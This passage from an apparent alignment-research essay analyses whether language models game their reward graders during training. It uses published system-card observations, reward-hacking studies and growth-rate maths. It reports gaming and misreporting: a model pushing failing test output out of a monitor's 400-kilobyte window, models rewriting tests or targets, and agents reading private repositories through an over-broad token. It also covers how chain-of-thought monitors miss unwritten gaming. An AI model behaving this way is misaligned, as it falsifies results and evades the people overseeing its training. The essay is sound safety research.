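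Schoen replied that this is plainly untrue of OpenAI's models, because the late o3 checkpoint explicitly tries to guess the reward, at great length and in many environments. Roger added a qualification to the essay and answered that Schoen's examples came from prompts that push the model towards scheming, such as tasks that give it a reason to break a rule and hide it. In Roger's view, the standard prediction is that a schemer would also scheme in environments that do not push it to.

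Schoen did not accept that this matters for training gaming, because a developer would use environments like these for safety training, and a model that games them is therefore gaming its training. Schoen also warned against drawing conclusions from the lack of reports from OpenAI's capability training, because the researchers had made no claims about what happens there. Roger conceded some uncertainty about o3, because the word "watchers" appears often even when the model is answering science questions.

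Roger's rejoinder is sound as a point about scheming, since none of the o3 results shows a model protecting a long-term goal during an ordinary task. It is much weaker as an objection to training gaming, particularly since OpenAI later reported that metagaming had also risen on engineering tasks that tested only capability. The contrast between R1 and o3 may have more to do with their tasks than with the models. A model gains little by speculating about the grader when a program checks the answer to a maths problem.

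### Grader awareness in Claude's training

Anthropic has published observations from training in the system cards that accompany its models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a task in which an early snapshot of the model had to add a post to a business's social media scheduler. Nothing in the task mentioned grading, but the model began to list what "the grader probably checks". In another task, the model had to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed. It speculated that the grader's clock might show an earlier date, and did not ask the user about the problem.

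These were ordinary office tasks with no pressure to misbehave, so Roger's reply does not apply. They did contain clues, such as a bare computer with only one usable application and unusually detailed instructions. Anthropic saw no clear cases of reasoning as overt as this in the final model.

To find out how common such episodes were, Anthropic reviewed automated summaries of several hundred thousand training transcripts and separately examined the network's internal activity in tens of thousands of episodes.

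| Share of sampled episodes | What Anthropic counted | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Internal signs of a grader when neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned one | Awareness |
| 0.5% | Internal signs of adapting to the grader instead of the intended objective, including in episodes whose prompts mentioned grading | Awareness that appears exploitative |
| About 0.1% | Speculation about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task's stated intent | Reasoning, sometimes with a resulting action |

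To get the 5% figure, Anthropic recorded the network's activity at 50 random points in each episode. A natural language autoencoder translated the activity at each point into a short description, and a Claude model judged whether the description reflected reasoning about a grader. This method could miss many cases, because if signs of such reasoning were present at 1% of the points in an episode, a sample of 50 would include one of those points only about 40% of the time.

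False alarms are just as much of a problem. With 50 descriptions per episode, a judge that wrongly flagged one description in a thousand would count about 5% of episodes as aware even if none were. Other early experiments gave Anthropic some confidence that the awareness is not just an artifact of the tool, but the company does not trust the method to give precise rates. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, also warns that most of Anthropic's evaluators come from the same family as the model, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

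The 0.1% figure is the closest to an integration rate, because it includes cases where the model chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch. In a sample of 300,000 episodes, that would be about 300. The integration rate could be higher, since the figure leaves out gaming that fits the intent of the task and gaming that the model never wrote about. It could also be lower, since some of the speculation counted in the figure may not have affected what the model did.

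Anthropic found no corresponding rise in bad behaviour. Opus 4.8 made fewer misleading claims about its own success than earlier models did. This is only limited support for the skeptic, because no evaluation specifically tested for training gaming. Another of Anthropic's models identified this gap when asked to review a draft of the card, and Anthropic agreed that it would ideally report better measurements.

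Opus 4.8 occasionally acted against a grader during Anthropic's internal use. In one case, a program showed the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript to a second model, which kept sending Opus 4.8 back to work because some tests were failing. Opus 4.8 read the program's code and decided that the second model was wrong. It then stopped writing the word "failed" and generated enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the 400 kilobytes that the second model saw. Anthropic describes attempts to bypass such graders as very rare.

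### Whether grader awareness earns reward

The reply is also correct only if some uses of self-knowledge increase reward. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, contains the most direct evidence of this from a production run. The researchers studied a somewhat different version of the model and caution that the final version may not behave the same way.

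They divided their coding environments by whether the risk of a model exploiting its grader was high or low. Awareness of the grader was considerably more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only there. Passive and exploitative awareness both became more common during training, although passive awareness increased more. Random false alarms would not produce this pattern, and a second measure of the network's activity gave consistent results. The tool could still be responding to some other feature of the high-risk environments.

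The model almost never wrote this awareness down. A monitor that read only the chain of thought flagged far fewer episodes than the analysis of internal activity did. This weakens any argument that a model lacks such awareness because its written reasoning doesn't mention it, including the argument based on Roger's observation about R1.

To test whether the awareness had any effect, Anthropic suppressed it. The researchers measured how the network's activity changed when a phrase about writing code also said that a grader would score the code or that the model was exploiting its judge. They then reduced this difference throughout the network while the model worked in high-risk environments. The model became less likely to present minor decisions as judgment calls, advertise its good conduct, or announce that it had followed instructions, and its reward for behaviour fell.

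This is good evidence that something related to grader awareness was earning reward, but it may not have been a belief about the grader. One of the phrases described a style that exploits a judge, so suppressing the difference might have removed the style directly. If so, the experiment weakened a habit without showing that the model reasoned about what its grader wanted. The habits were also superficial, and the researchers saw no sign that the awareness was significantly harming the model's alignment.

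Another experiment suggests that awareness explains only part of the behaviour. When Anthropic rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the same habits became less common and reward fell, but grader awareness declined only modestly. Grader awareness was low in transcripts of actual internal use. The model seems to show these habits on tasks that resemble its training, whether or not it is thinking about a grader each time.

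Anthropic's later system cards contain related signs, though they don't measure the same thing. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is significantly more likely than earlier models to mention that it may be being tested, which measures stated awareness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties. With Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that OpenAI agents involved in a break-in during one such evaluation had seemed mainly interested in how the evaluation was scored.

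## The integration rate the inertness argument would have to establish

Whether the rates observed at OpenAI and Anthropic are low enough for the inertness argument depends on whether the argument requires that gaming never occur or only that it stay uncommon. The rate of gaming would have to be near one in 100 million for a long training run to probably contain none. A rate of a few in a thousand might be low enough to keep gaming from becoming common, depending on how training treats rare behaviour and how quickly honest work improves.

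### Whether gaming appears at all

If a model attempts gaming in a share p of its rollouts, a run of N rollouts contains about Np gaming attempts. At a rate of one in 100,000, a million rollouts would contain about ten. The chance of at least one gaming attempt is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which stays below 5% only if p is below about 0.05/N.

Published runs vary widely in size. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts each. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a study of how models learn to use tools, describes a research-scale run of 500 steps of 1,280 rollouts each. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes separate runs for different skills, and the two listed here used 2,048 rollouts per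 step. The last two columns are illustrative calculations.

| Run | Rollouts | Gaming attempts if p is 1 in 100,000 | Rate at which even one attempt is unlikely (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 5.3 million | 53 | 1 in 104 million |
| *Knowing When to Ask* | 640,000 | 6 | 1 in 12 million |
| K2-Horizon, tool use (100 steps) | 205,000 | 2 | 1 in 4 million |
| K2-Horizon, web search (40 steps) | 82,000 | 0.8 | 1 in 1.6 million |

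The K2-Horizon figures are minimums, because its developers discarded groups in which every rollout earned the same reward and generated others to replace them. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training a coding agent across about 120,000 environments, which implies at least that many rollouts. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish comparable totals, but Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from one model's training, so its runs are at least that large.

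A few appearances may not be enough. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues fitted this formula to 400 runs of their puzzle experiment, where C is the expected number of groups in which the rare action wins at least once:

chance of take-off = 1 − exp(−exp(−5.75 + 3.47 log₁₀ C))

Suppose that the formula held for a run the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, with 332,800 groups of sixteen rollouts, and that nine in ten gaming attempts succeeded. Gaming would have about a 3% chance of taking off from a starting rate of one in a million, 66% from one in 100,000, and almost 100% from one in 10,000. The group size matters too. K2-Horizon's tool-use run had only 1,600 groups, of 128 rollouts each, so gaming would have to succeed on about one rollout in 5,800 to have an even chance of taking off.

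These numbers could easily be wrong by a large factor. The puzzle models needed two or three times as many successful groups with a lower learning rate or a simpler optimiser. A formula fitted to several model sizes and training methods also failed to predict results for a size left out of the fit. The largest puzzle model had 85 million parameters, while K2-Horizon's largest has about 380 billion. In the puzzle, practice with the familiar tool also could never catch up.

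### Whether it grows before honest work catches up

On real tasks, honest work usually improves during training, and gaming's advantage shrinks. Suppose that the advantage starts at D and decays at a rate a, so that after time t it is D e^(−at). With k as the learning speed, the total push towards gaming over an unlimited run is

K = ∫ k D e^(−at) dt = kD/a

Because K is finite, a strategy that starts below a certain frequency never becomes common, however long training continues. That threshold follows from the growth equations.

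Under replicator dynamics, the logit of p rises by K in total. To reach 50% from a starting rate of p, it has to rise by ln((1 − p)/p), so gaming reaches 50% only if

p > 1/(1 + e^K)

For K = 10 this is one in 22,027, or about 0.0045%.

Under plain gradient ascent, gaming reaches 50% only if

1/p − 1/(1 − p) + 2 ln((1 − p)/p) < K

At p = 13.4%, the three terms are about 7.5, −1.2 and 3.7, which add up to 10. Gaming therefore has to start above about 13%. If it started at 1%, it would end at about 1.1%.

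| Total push (K) | Minimum starting rate, replicator dynamics | Minimum starting rate, plain gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 13% |
| 100 | effectively none | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | effectively none | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | effectively none | 0.010% |

When K is large, the minimum under plain gradient ascent is close to 1/K. Under replicator dynamics, the minimum falls so fast as K grows that in practice it matters only whether gaming appears at all.

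The same K doesn't mean the same speed of learning under both rules, so it is fairer to compare them by training steps. Suppose that at its full initial advantage, gaming would take ten steps to rise from 50% to 60% under either rule. If the advantage halves every 100 steps, gaming has to start above 0.29% under replicator dynamics and 5.3% under plain gradient ascent. If it halves every 1,000 steps, the threshold is effectively zero under replicator dynamics and 0.44% under plain gradient ascent. No single integration rate would therefore establish the inertness argument, because the rate required depends on the update rule, the size of the advantage and the competition from honest work.

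#### What changes the total push

The most important assumption here is that gaming's advantage fades to nothing. If honest work levels off at a lower reward than gaming earns, some advantage remains, and in these equations a low starting rate then only delays gaming. *K2-Horizon* reports that its search model's average score rose from 55.4% to 61.8% and stayed flat after step 20. The tool-use model's score rose from 47.3% to 53.0% over 100 steps. At the end of training, reliably exploiting either grader would still have earned much more reward than honest work. By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, which would have removed most of any advantage gaming had on such problems.

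A small penalty on each attempt strengthens the skeptic's case. Suppose that gaming at first gains 0.5, that this gain fades to zero, and that each attempt carries a constant penalty of 0.05. If K would be 10 without the penalty, it reaches only about 6.7 by the time the gain has shrunk to the size of the penalty. The minimum starting rate rises from 0.0045% to about 0.12% under replicator dynamics, and from 13% to about 20% under plain gradient ascent. Once the gain falls below the penalty, training reduces gaming, even if it had become common.

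Transfer between tasks has the opposite effect, because the pushes from different tasks add up, as in *Physics of RL*. Models seem to differ in how much their habits of exploiting graders transfer. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes experiments on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for hacks. The researchers suspect that Qwen 3 models do not carry a propensity to hack from one problem to the next, whereas OpenAI's gpt-oss models did so much more readily after finetuning. For a model like Qwen 3, the push on each problem might have to be large enough by itself.

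Real training can also be much faster than the speed invented for the illustration. In K2-Horizon's run on office documents and similar work, the share of rollouts with an invalid tool call fell from 32.2% to 0.10%, mostly within the first 30 steps. At the illustration's speed, plain gradient ascent would need about 6,000 steps for that drop. The comparison is loose, since the reward included a specific penalty for invalid calls and each rollout contained many turns, while reasoning about a grader might affect a rollout only once. But a skeptic can't assume that K is small just because a run has few steps.

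### How much testing a low rate requires

A skeptic who had settled on a threshold would still need to show that the model's rate is below it. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent samples is (1 − r)^n. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so finding no cases rules out higher rates with 95% confidence. OpenAI found no cases of sandbagging in 600 attempts, so the rate could still be as high as 0.5%. To lower that limit to one in 100,000, researchers would need about 300,000 samples with no cases.

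Showing that gaming would probably never appear in a training run of N rollouts takes far more evidence. The integration rate has to be below about 0.05/N, and a test can establish that only with about 58N clean samples. For a run the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, that is about 311 million samples.

These figures assume that a monitor catches every case. If it catches half of them, the required number of samples doubles. If it reads only the chain of thought and the model games its training without writing about it, no number of samples is enough.

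A monitor can also miss gaming if it looks for the wrong kind. Khalifa and colleagues examined the hacks of two models in detail and found different methods. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen examples of hacks, rewrote the test in almost every case. Qwen2.5-3B, which discovered hacking during reinforcement learning, never edited the test file but changed the target number to one it could reach. A search for altered tests would have missed all of the smaller model's hacks, which occurred on about 60% of problems.

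#### The tasks where gaming pays

A low average rate is not enough if gaming is concentrated on the tasks that reward it. If researchers spread 300,000 clean samples evenly over 1,000 kinds of task, they have only 300 of each, and the rate on any one kind could still be as high as 1%. To show that the rate is at most one in 100,000 on every kind, they would need 300 million clean samples.

Forecasting might reduce the number. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each of a set of prompts was to produce a harmful response, then predicted the highest probability in a much larger set. Their method has three steps:

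1. Convert each prompt's probability P into a score, −ln(−ln P), which spreads out the very small values.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least that high.
3. Extend the line to the share that corresponds to the larger set, such as one prompt in 90,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts about dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Of these forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% were too low. Researchers could use the same method to forecast a model's gaming rate on the most tempting task in a training set. This would be harder, because Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of particular wording directly from the model, and gaming has no standard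 wording. The method also assumes that the larger set resembles the smaller one, so a new kind of grader could invalidate the forecast.

Another method is to make rare behaviour more common and then correct for that. EleutherAI finetuned a copy of a model on exploits without any reasoning, had the copy write reasoning that led to exploits, and gave that reasoning to the original model to continue. It then weighted the results by how likely the original model was to have written the reasoning itself. Early in training, this underestimated the true exploit rates by orders of magnitude. The method may still give a useful early warning, but a skeptic needs an upper limit, which an estimate that is far too low can't provide.

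#### Every checkpoint

Training changes the integration rate, so a limit established for one checkpoint may not hold for the next. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the late o3 checkpoint had the highest gaming rate, which tests of only the early checkpoint and the deployed model would have missed. OpenAI reports that metagaming has also increased in more recent training runs.

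Testing whether the rate is below one in 100,000 at each of ten checkpoints would take about 3 million samples. Monitoring the training rollouts might be more practical, since the developer generates them anyway. If a perfect monitor found no gaming in 5.3 million rollouts, the average rate during that run was probably below one in 1.8 million. This would be strong evidence about the completed run, but not about a run with different tasks or a more capable model.

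### How the observed rates compare

Most of the published rates measure awareness or reasoning, so they aren't direct estimates of p. Where the comparison makes some sense, the last two columns give the number of cases in a run the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's and the total push that gaming would need to reach 50% under plain gradient ascent.

| Observation | Rate | What it measures | Cases in 5.3 million rollouts | Push needed (K) |
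|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 wrote that its alignment might be under test | 2% → 20.6% | Awareness | — | — |
| Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of a grader that nobody had mentioned | About 5% | Awareness | — | — |
| Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of adapting to its grader | 0.5% | Awareness that appears exploitative | — | — |
| Opus 4.8 speculated about satisfying its grader in unintended ways | About 0.1% | Reasoning, sometimes with a resulting action | 5,300 | 1,000 |
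| Metagaming in OpenAI's Codex conversations | About 0.01% | Reasoning in deployment, where no task reward is at stake | 530 | 10,000 |

The closest of these figures to an integration rate is 0.1%. That is about 100,000 times too high for gaming to be unlikely to appear in a run of that size, and about 150 times the rate at which the puzzle formula gives successful gaming an even chance of taking off. For models like Opus 4.8, it is therefore very hard to defend any version of the inertness argument that depends on the model never trying to game its training.

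The skeptic's case is stronger on growth. In the illustration where the advantage halves every 1,000 steps, a rate of 0.1% is below the 0.44% that plain gradient ascent requires, so gaming would stay rare. For gaming to become common from 0.1%, even with unlimited training, the advantage would have to take at least about 4,300 steps to halve. The observed rate is therefore compatible with gaming either staying rare or becoming common.

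The measured rate is an imperfect stand-in for the starting rate. Anthropic measured it during training, when reinforcement might already have raised or lowered it, and averaged it over many tasks. If all the cases came from a tenth of the tasks, the rate on those tasks would be 1%, and the required push would be only about 108.

Some real advantages do last long enough. The most susceptible models that Khalifa and colleagues trained began to exploit the test within about 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Their starting rate was near zero, but nobody measured it precisely enough to say which threshold they had crossed.

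### What skeptics could show instead

A skeptic doesn't have to show that gaming is rare if it fails for some other reason. It might not last, it might depend on guesses that are usually wrong, or it might earn no more reward than honest work. Evidence for any of these would be more useful than another measurement of the gap between what models know and what they do.

#### Gaming does not last

The case against persistence applies mainly to schemers. Researchers could test this by finetuning two copies of a model to game their training on 5% of rollouts, one to get reward and the other to protect a preference that lowers its reward on ordinary tasks. They would then put both copies through the same long run of reinforcement learning and check at intervals whether the gaming and the preference had survived. If both faded in the second copy but gaming grew in the first, the skeptic would have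 a good argument against scheming like the second copy's, but not against training gaming in general.

The test would also need a period in which gaming was not rewarded, followed by one in which it was rewarded again. A strategy that fails to spread at first can still spread later. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues continued training from runs in which the rare action had not spread, and it then spread in 21 of 30 cases, compared with 9 of 10 for runs that started from the original model. They could not distinguish this difference from chance.

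Starting again from the original model was more effective at preventing take-off. The action took off in 9 out of 10 cases with a single training run. When the same amount of training was split into two, four or eight separate runs, it took off at least once in 7, 5 and 3 cases out of 10. Developers who train separate models for different skills and then merge them, as K2-Horizon's did, may therefore give a rare strategy less opportunity to take off than a single long run would. Nobody seems to have tested this for gaming.

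#### Guesses about the grader are too unreliable

Researchers can fairly easily test whether q is below the break-even point by comparing a model's guesses with what the grader checks. About 80 guesses would distinguish a reliability of 30% from a break-even point of 40%. At a gaming rate of 0.1%, collecting that many would take about 80,000 rollouts. Researchers could get them sooner by asking the model to guess, but a model that guesses only when the answer seems obvious would probably be right more often than one that has to guess every time.

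This defence may fail with further training, and gaming can still grow on the few tasks where the right guess is easy, even if average reliability is low. A convincing result would have to show that q stays below the break-even point on each major kind of task and at successive checkpoints.

#### Gaming has no advantage over honest work

A skeptic's most promising claim is that gaming earns no more reward than good honest work. This would count against both schemers and models that simply want reward, except when gaming is already the more common way to succeed.

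The claim also takes much less data to test. Researchers could collect passages in which a model reasons about its grader and insert them into its reasoning on some attempts. On other attempts, they could insert passages of similar length about the task, then compare the rewards. When about half of all attempts pass, roughly 19,000 attempts of each kind would measure the difference to within one percentage point. Comparing attempts that happen to mention the grader with those that don't would be misleading, because a model may think about the grader mostly when it is struggling.

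Rarity is a much better defence against gaming when gaming has only a small advantage. In the illustration where the advantage halves every 1,000 steps, gaming with an initial advantage of 0.5 has to start above 0.44% to reach 50% under plain gradient ascent. With an initial advantage of 0.01, all else equal, it has to start above about 25%. A skeptic who showed that the advantage was this small would hardly need to measure p.

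The researchers should repeat the comparison at later checkpoints to measure how the advantage changes as honest work improves, and run it separately for each kind of grader. Anthropic's suppression experiment suggests that something related to grader awareness earned reward in environments where the grader was easy to exploit, so the claim is probably false for those environments. The claim is much more plausible for graders that check the whole task and have few flaws. Inserted passages can't test reasoning that a model never writes down, so researchers would also need to suppress internal activity in the model.

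Developers can help make the claim true by repairing graders and penalising exploits, but one mistake can make it false. *K2-Horizon* describes giving agents an access token for the code-hosting site GitHub so that they could make more requests. The token also accidentally gave them access to the developers' private repositories, where they could find solutions to their tasks. Any measurement of the advantage made before that change would have been out of date as soon as the agents had the token.
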